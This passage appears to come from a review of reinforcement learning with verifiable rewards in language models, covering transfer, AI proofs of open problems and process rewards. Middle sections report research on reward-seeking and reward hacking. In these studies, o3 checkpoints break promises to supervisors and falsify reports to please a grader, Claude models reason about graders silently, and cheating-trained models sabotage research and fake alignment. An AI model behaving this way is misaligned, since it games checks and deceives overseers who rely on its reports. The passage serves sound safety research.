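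| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge, here another language model, prefers the model's response to that of a reference model.

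Training on chat, which used no answer key, improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. In Yin and colleagues' analysis, the share of MATH-500 responses with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on chat. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because correct solutions with a badly formatted answer were rare from the start. The reward model may be able to recognise sound reasoning, or the base model may already have had the ability and needed only a little training to use it. The second possibility would explain why 1,000 chat prompts were enough to reach 76.4%. On the harder AIME problems, training on mathematics with an answer check still did slightly better, at 14.3% compared with 11.7% for training on chat.

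Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker. Training with an answer check improves conversation compared with an untrained base model, but the check does not reward clarity or tact, and a model trained this way scored far below one trained on chat. Using questions from many subjects narrowed the gap only slightly. A second judge, from the Gemini family, gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order.

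### Proofs of open problems

Unlike a high benchmark score, a machine-checked proof of an open problem can't come from a memorised answer or rest on flawed reasoning.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle around, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions the year before. OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026).

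The same month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the task of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts, and according to the hypothesis, every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, as Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. One of its Claude models found the core algorithm without human input. Many papers had assumed the hypothesis, so a model that only repeated its training text would have been more likely to defend it than to refute it.

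Other successes include the solutions to several of Paul Erdős's problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Models can draw on ideas they have read when they solve such problems. An earlier OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, one expert says that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model hadn't credited. Failing to credit them is a serious fault in scholarship, but using known ideas to solve a new problem is still transferable understanding in the sense used here.

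Writing a research proof is also different from giving a short answer. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes attempts at ten research problems that require complete arguments, whose correctness is hard to establish without experts. Writing such proofs would be a striking case of transfer if developers had rewarded a model only for short answers, but they may well have rewarded proofs too.

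### Physics calculations and paid work

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are close to what these models practise, so the proofs are better evidence of transfer to unsolved problems than of transfer to other subjects. Physics is slightly further from that practice. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. The model could not have memorised the answers, because they were unpublished, but the problems were well defined and relied heavily on mathematics.

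Paid work is much more varied. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

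GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same report, so a model that solved nearly all of the physics calculations failed on about four-fifths of the freelance projects. The gap suggests that skill at well-defined problems doesn't carry over automatically to ordinary jobs, although the two tests have different standards and a project can fail because of poor tools or visual work as well as poor reasoning. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't measure transfer on its own, because developers may have trained their models directly on similar work.

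### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. Narrow preparation for the problem is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we can't tell from this description which tasks the model was rewarded for, or whether the rewards were based only on answers, on whole proofs or on something else.

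The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that the laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different simulated environments, will produce general problem-solving skills. If his description is accurate, frontier models have practised on a far wider range of tasks than the models in the controlled experiments.

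Training models to reason on mathematics and code has produced more than test performance. Models trained this way have proved theorems nobody had proved before and done calculations whose answers nobody had published. A model with these abilities can still take shortcuts, as some GPT-5 models did when asked to find rules for trains.

The results don't show which reward produced the abilities, or how much any reward contributed, because pre-training, model size, supervised examples and the computing power available for each problem also changed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the "millions of dollars", to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician working on closely related research publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction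 from that work. For another proof, Scientific American describes a prompt that had the model divide the work among up to 64 agents, a known way to reduce false proofs.

The use of many agents matters to the dispute over pass@k because, when a computer can check a proof, one success in thousands of attempts is enough. A model might therefore solve an open problem without being reliable. To find out what the rewards contributed, a laboratory would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, then give them the same problems and the same computing power. No one has published such a comparison for the October proofs.

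### Patel's doubts and change of mind

In a June essay, Patel asks whether the industry's bet will work outside subjects that are easy to practise. Patel argues that because current models need an enormous number of attempts to learn, a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once in a simulation that always restarts from the same point. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the software.

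Patel's main example is using a computer to shop, book events or file taxes. Models have improved more slowly at these tasks than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Patel attributes this partly to the difficulty of practising, because a thousand agents can't train on Amazon's real checkout page and realistic copies of websites take a lot of work to build. Patel accepts that there are other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pre-training. The example still bears on transfer, because models would need less practice on websites if skill at programming carried over strongly.

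Starting a company or winning an election is harder to practise, because the result may take years and nobody can replay events thousands of times to find out which decision mattered. Patel also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may get worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, while admitting that this may read too much into the remark. Patel calls the extent of generalisation "an open empirical question", and credits RLVR with producing agents that can try different strategies on an unfamiliar problem and recover from setbacks. Patel thinks these abilities are enough for agents to start learning from real work.

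Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year, superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of progress in subjects where answers can be checked and what that progress implies for AI research.

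This change of mind is more about timelines than transfer. The November forecast depends on AI becoming very good at AI research, where researchers can often run many experiments and measure the results, and then speeding up the development of better systems. It doesn't require skill at mathematics to turn directly into skill at business or politics. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work.

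## Can models learn to pursue the reward itself?

A model trained on many kinds of problems may carry over a habit of working out what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its responses. This habit would raise scores in every subject that has a grader, so it could easily be mistaken for transferable understanding. Unlike the shortcuts described earlier, such as listing train names to get past one faulty verifier, it is useful with any verifier, including a perfect one.

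Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this habit reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, ignores the request and tries to satisfy the grader.

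Reward-seeking can't replace ability. A model that seeks reward for a correct proof still has to find one, so the proofs of open problems remain evidence of ability. Reward-seeking affects how a model uses its abilities, and it causes problems when the grader is wrong or absent, or when it rewards something the user doesn't want.

### Reward-seeking without cheating

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) complains that people keep confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. It had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking. For example, a model that could pass a coding task's tests by writing the expected outputs into its program might solve the task properly because it reasons that a grader would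 probably catch the cheating. The model might well cheat if it expected to get away with it.

Ordinary tests can't identify such a model, because it behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the designer wants. Its chain of thought may reveal that it is pursuing reward, but it can also leave out the real reason for an answer. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either. When Højmark and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between a grader's preferred coding style and the user's, the model treated this as a test and chose the user's style.

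### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's graders reward a particular coding style. For example, the graders might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. A second set described another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the alternative, an explicit loop. They trained one copy of the model on both sets and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what each authority wanted, because a model that read about other models obeying graders might imitate them.

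The researchers included the second authority because of a problem in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. That assumption fails if the documents state that users want the opposite.

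The measure compares how often the two copies use the style:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the style and the other authority doesn't) − logit(rate when their preferences are swapped)

Here logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R)), using natural logarithms. A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Logits keep the gap sensitive to differences in styles that are already very common or very rare. A difference between 40% and 60% gives a gap of 0.81, while one between 97% and 99% gives 1.12, because the exceptions fall by two-thirds, from 3% to 1%.

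To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the authority each version was trained to please. But on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and training shifted it towards users, but not enough to reverse that preference. The method is therefore probably better at comparing versions of a model than at judging one version on its own.

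### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs drawn from four authorities, and two directions of preference. The fourth authority was a set of invented EU regulations, used as a control. The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

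On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. The gaps among those other authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints had just been better at absorbing documents, those gaps would probably have widened too. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

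They also tried a preference with more at stake than style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while another learned the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and it can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, with the gap calculated from the published rates:

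| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion changed little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. It then mostly kept its promise, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. This improvement is fragile, because the honesty might disappear if the model stopped believing that the grader rewards it.

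In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader runs unit tests, it makes the promise and breaks it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it is striking, but they found a similar difference between checkpoints on a second task, where the model can succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators. The honesty documents described situations much like the promise test, which may have made the new beliefs unusually easy to apply there.

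This is strong evidence that one production run made a model more sensitive to its grader. Another company's models also show signs of this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders without writing this down, increasingly as training went on. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so some of that reward seems to have depended on the representation.

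### The replication on Olmo 3

Meinke writes that models now generally become reward-seekers. The best counterexample so far is *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by vigji (2026), who repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 during a training course and found that RLVR did not make the model side more with its grader. The Allen Institute for AI has published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so anyone can compare them.

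Several differences could explain this. Olmo 3 is probably much smaller than o3 and had far less reinforcement learning, so it may never have learned to represent its grader clearly, or had much to gain from doing so. It was also trained on human-style preferences before RLVR, whereas the o3 run had no safety training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that this preference training nearly eliminated Olmo's remarks about being tested and that RLVR brought some of them back. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the roughly three extra weeks of RLVR that produced Olmo 3.1 about doubled the rate of these remarks. A model probably has to notice that it is being tested before it can work for the grader, so a longer run might give a different result.

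The training method may also matter, since vigji trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model, while Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's weights. But adapters can't be the whole explanation, because they were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b. A model might also fail to recall the documents when it starts coding, as happened on some tasks in the original study. The experiment would then find no reward-seeking even if the model were capable of it.

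For now, the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that RLVR automatically produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which have had much more RLVR.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Training a model to hack its rewards seems to make it follow the grader's supposed preferences more closely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two models to do this, and Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's use of comprehensions in code followed the grader's supposed preference. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning only a few specific cheats would not explain the change in coding style.

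Learning to cheat can also lead to behaviour that no grader rewards. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that normally means success, so the tests appeared to pass.

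Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests unrelated to coding rewards. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

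Reward-seeking alone doesn't explain all of this, because helping a malicious user earns no reward from a grader. The model seems to have learned something broader from being rewarded for acts it understood to be forbidden. A remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that cheating is acceptable, supports this interpretation. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same with and without these instructions, so the wider misbehaviour must have depended on how the model interpreted the cheating as well as on the reward.

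The researchers had supplied the knowledge of cheating and chosen tasks where cheating worked, so the study shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes similar effects in open models. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, from the same family in which vigji found no increase in reward-seeking after ordinary RLVR. Inoculation prompting isn't a complete fix, since Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour.

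### Why variety may spread the habit

Apollo Research and its co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. A trait is anything a response may or may not show, such as checking an answer or thinking about the grader. The difference α − β in the theorem about GRPO is a simple example of a pressure on a trait. The researchers checked the framework against several training set-ups and models, and they hope measurements will replace arguments about which traits training favours.

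The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trains for 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy raises its weight by 1%. A trick that works on only one type of task starts with 100 times the weight of a general strategy that works on every type. If training uses only that type of task, both grow equally and the trick keeps its 100-fold advantage. If developers instead divide the updates equally among ten types of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy gets all 1,000 updates and grows about 21,000-fold, ending with roughly 77 times the weight of any one trick.

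*Physics of RL*, a mathematical post, similarly finds that reward-seeking can become dominant in its toy model if the training environments are varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs. A response to *Physics of RL* points out that this happens only if an update in one environment also strengthens reward-seeking in others. It adds that thinking about reward may help a model find effective strategies faster, even if doing so brings little reward at first.

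Training on varied tasks should spread sound problem-solving habits as well as reward-seeking, because breaking a problem into parts or checking a result also works across many tasks. If every grader is accurate, both approaches can earn full marks, and adding more tasks favours neither. Flawed graders favour reward-seeking, because a model that studies its grader can find a new flaw in each environment, which doesn't help a model that just solves the problem. Developers who add many new environments with hastily written checks could therefore get both broad gains in test scores and more reward-seeking.

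Most tests of transfer change the problem but keep the grader's aims the same, so they can't distinguish these habits. The o3 experiment kept the tasks fixed and changed what the model believed about the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the team that ran the experiment, includes the question of whether a reward-seeker is harder to correct once developers have found it. The team thinks the case for worrying is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now in order to do something else later.

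## Do rewards for intermediate steps lead to better reasoning?

Rewarding the steps of a solution can make a model more accurate, but there is much less evidence that it makes the reasoning sounder. Models trained on step scores alone have learned to write steps that score well but solve almost no problems. Step scores have worked better when added to a check on the final answer.

A process reward is one kind of reward shaping, which means adding terms to the main reward to guide learning. Both reward shaping and the main theorem about it are older than language models.

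### What shaping can't change

Extra rewards can distract a learner from its real task. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form is

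extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. For a language model, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Over a whole solution of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

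Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If a finished response has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on the problem. Shaping therefore adds the same total to every response to a problem and doesn't change which way of answering is best. The theorem holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one.

Suppose the potential is the model's chance of reaching the right answer, γ is 1 and the model starts with a 40% chance:

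| Response | Potential over time | Extra rewards | Sum | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, right answer | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, right answer | 0.4, 1, 0 | +0.6, −1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | +0.1, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The right answers still score exactly 1 more than the wrong one, and the shortcut still scores the same as the sound method. If a shortcut already earns the full reward, potential-based shaping leaves it optimal. To remove the shortcut, a designer has to change what earns the reward, as the verifier that renamed the trains did, or change the problems, as shuffling the multiple-choice options did.

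The guarantee covers the best policy (a policy is a way of choosing what to do in each state), but not the policy that a limited training run finds, so shaping could still help a model find a sound method sooner. Standard GRPO can't provide this benefit because it adds up the rewards within each response and subtracts the group's mean, which removes the −0.4 from all three responses and leaves the update unchanged. Only an algorithm that gives each step its own credit can use the extra information.

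Most process rewards for language models don't have the safe form. If a right answer earns 1 and each correct step adds 0.1, a response with 20 correct but pointless steps and a wrong answer earns 2.0, while a five-step solution with the right answer earns 1.5. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other addition may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. A designer who wants to penalise methods that reach the right answer by luck has to give up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, because the aim is to change which responses are best.

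### From human labels to process reward models

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared supervising only the outcome with supervising the steps on school mathematics problems. According to Palandye, Glick and Kaul's *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), supervising only the outcome needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while supervising the steps substantially reduced reasoning errors. A year later, Lightman and colleagues used PRM800K, a large set of human labels for individual steps, to train a model that judges solutions. On the harder problems in MATH, it outperformed a model trained only on outcomes. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong.

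Lightman and colleagues' model is a process reward model, which takes a problem and a partial solution and scores each step. Developers train some of these models to predict whether a step is correct, and others to predict the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. The second target needs no human judge, because a program can generate several continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step's target is 0.75.

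The main change since 2023 has been in how steps are labelled. Labelling every step by hand costs far more than labelling answers, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, so later developers turned to sampled continuations and to labels from other language models. But scoring a step by its continuations has the same weakness as outcome rewards, because a flawed step gets a high score if the model often reaches the right answer after it, whether by luck or by correcting the mistake.

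Researchers use these models to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through partial ones, and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. To compute a reward, they often combine the step scores into one number by taking the last score, the lowest score or the product. These methods can give very different rewards. If every step scores 0.95, the last and lowest scores are 0.95 however long the solution is, but the product is 0.60 for ten steps and 0.36 for twenty.

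### When step scores are the whole reward

A process reward model that works well for choosing among existing solutions can fail as a training reward, because the model being trained adapts to the reward model's mistakes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used each of two process reward models as the only reward when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems.

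With the first, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model wrote elaborate, fluent solutions that were wrong. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained model's responses to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's responses, 0.641 for the trained model's, and 0.472 for the trained model's after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain from training, or 43%.

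Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changes their scores. The average drop was 0.02 for a larger Skywork scorer. The 43% therefore probably reflects wording that the model learned to use because it scored well. Almost all the answers were wrong, so the other 57% is evidence only that the scorer misjudges some content as well as style, not that the mathematics improved.

The second scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first mistake in a solution, and the reward was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistake for the scorer to detect.

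The conditions were unfavourable for a process reward because the model was small, could solve hardly any of the problems at first, and earned nothing for a right answer. But Gupta and Joshi list a similar collapse from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), where a model rewarded only by step scores fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K, a much easier set of problems. *VeriGate* also found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions to harder problems got low scores, so step scores are least reliable on the problems where a model most needs guidance. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers on 4,687 solutions and found that changes with no effect on correctness could still alter the scores. Two of the scorers were most sensitive to added steps, which a model could easily learn to exploit.

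A program that can check steps exactly avoids some of these problems. Palandye and colleagues trained a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K, whose reference solutions include the intermediate calculations. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a reference calculation, with a penalty for writing more than one and a half times as many steps. They compared it with an outcome reward and with mixtures of the two:

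| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning on 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |

Rewarding steps raised accuracy by 10 points. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so rewarding steps differs less from rewarding outcomes than it seems to. According to the paper's abstract, the steps-only model also produced more valid steps, but the published figures show the reverse. Only 10 of its 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model. Its solutions had about six more steps than the reference solutions, and often repeated or contradicted earlier steps. Only 64% of its steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model, even though it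 had been rewarded for matching them. These figures are rough because they come from only 45 problems, but they don't support the idea that rewarding a model for correct steps makes it write better arguments.

### Keeping the final answer in charge

Several methods from 2026 use step scores without letting them outweigh the answer check. Agrawal and colleagues use them only when every response in a group is wrong, a case in which GRPO provides no training signal. Each step's credit then depends on the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, relative to the group's average. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, every response was wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through them. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters.

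Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model gains no advantage from a habit that raises all of a group's credits by the same amount, because subtracting the average removes the increase. The proof doesn't cover padding a response with extra steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a three-step response gets a credit of 1.5, and the first step of a six-step response gets 3. A model could in principle gain by adding steps, though only on problems where it always fails.

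PROGRS, from Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, uses step scores in every group but adjusts them according to the outcome:

final advantage = outcome advantage + λ × adjusted process score

The outcome advantage is the usual one from GRPO, and λ sets the weight of the step scores. A response with the right answer keeps its process score. For a response with a wrong answer, PROGRS subtracts the average process score of all the wrong responses in the group. The process scores of the wrong responses then average zero, and step scores only determine which of them training discourages less.

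In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.809, but the model assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 0.75. Its argument is orderly, so its process score is 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for the wrong responses in that group. Subtracting that average gives an adjusted score of 0.093.

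Suppose that two of the eight responses in the group are right and that λ is 1. Each wrong response then has an outcome advantage of −0.58. The raw score would raise the orderly wrong response to +0.16, so training would reinforce it. The adjusted score raises it only to −0.48.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems and compared PROGRS with an outcome-only method:

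| Training | Responses per problem | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| PROGRS with raw scores for wrong answers | 8 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% |

Without the adjustment, most of the benefit disappeared, and the model did slightly worse on MATH-500 than with no step scores. With four responses per problem, PROGRS reached 74.1% on MATH-500, while four other ways of using step scores reached 61–66%.

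The researchers argue that the adjustment makes updates less noisy without changing their average. That looks wrong, because they subtract a constant only from the wrong responses, and the claim would hold only if they subtracted it from every response. Making all the wrong responses less likely makes right ones more likely, so the adjustment also changes the direction of training, which may be much of the reason it works.

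The gains are also less uniform with a larger model. At 7 billion parameters, PROGRS led on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, but on AMC it scored 57.0% while an outcome-only model scored 66.0%. The comparison counts responses but not the compute used to run the scorer. All of these tests grade final answers, so they don't show whether the steps became sounder.

Length can serve as a crude substitute for step scores. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives longer wrong answers a small bonus, which is larger on problems the model rarely solves, and longer right answers a small penalty. Both adjustments stay below half a point, so every right answer still earns more than every wrong one. On the 2025 AIME, this raised the pass@64 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.5% to 57.9%. A bonus for long wrong answers may encourage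 a model to explore, but it also rewards padding.

### Five rewards on two puzzles

Tests on ordinary mathematics problems can rarely show whether a better score came from a better method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) chose two puzzles with well-known solution methods and generated only examples with a single best solution. This let them check the solution itself as well as the number the model reported.

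In activity scheduling, the model gets a list of activities with start and finish times and must choose as many as possible without any overlap:

| Activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 06:09 | 07:13 | 07:29 | 08:24 | 04:48 |
| Finish | 07:24 | 08:23 | 09:28 | 10:18 | 06:14 |

The standard method sorts the activities by finish time, which gives 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. It then goes through the list in order and takes each activity that starts no earlier than the last chosen one ends. It skips 1 and 3, so the solution is the sequence 5, 2, 4, and the answer is its length, 3.

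In the other puzzle, the model must find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest rising sequence that can be made by deleting entries without reordering the rest. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606 (rows 3, 4 and 5), so the answer is again 3. One method goes through the list and calculates the length of the longest rising sequence ending at each number. It adds 1 to the greatest length already found for a smaller number. For this list, the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

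Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates on lists of some lengths and tested it on lists of others, between 5 and 16 entries. They tried five rewards:

- The answer reward is 1 for the right number.
- The answer and format reward gives 90% of its weight to the number and 10% to the layout. They used it only for subsequences.
- The exact sequence reward is 1 if the whole sequence is right.
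- The prefix reward gives partial credit for the part of the sequence that is right before the first mistake, less 0.1 if the length is wrong. For the schedule above, 5, 2, 3 would earn 2/3.
- The sorting reward is 1 if the model lists the activities in the right order of finish time. They used it only for scheduling.

The table gives accuracy by majority vote over 256 responses:

| Reward | Scheduling: answer | Scheduling: sequence | Subsequence: answer | Subsequence: sequence |
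|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 68% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% | 63% | 42% |
| Prefix | 75% | 71% | 70% | 40% |

On scheduling, the answer reward improved both measures. The untrained model scored 24% on answers and 0.4% on sequences, so rewarding the number alone taught the model a good deal about finding the schedule. On subsequences, the same reward raised the answer score, but the sequence score stayed low. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short final answers. The format reward kept the responses long, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model never worked through, and the sequences were no better.

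A low sequence score doesn't prove that the model was guessing the length. The method above finds the length before it identifies the rows, so a model could compute the length correctly and still report the wrong rows. But a model that has stopped writing out its working has to do all of this internally, and its answers are right a little over half the time, so a quick estimate is the more likely explanation.

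Of the richer rewards discussed here, rewarding the sequence worked most clearly. It raised sequence accuracy from about 8% to about 40% on subsequences and doubled it on scheduling, and it also improved the answers. This reward checks a fuller final solution and ignores the steps that led to it, so it isn't strictly a process reward. Checking the sequence also makes the reward hard to game, because very few wrong methods will produce the one correct sequence.

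### What happened to the sorting step

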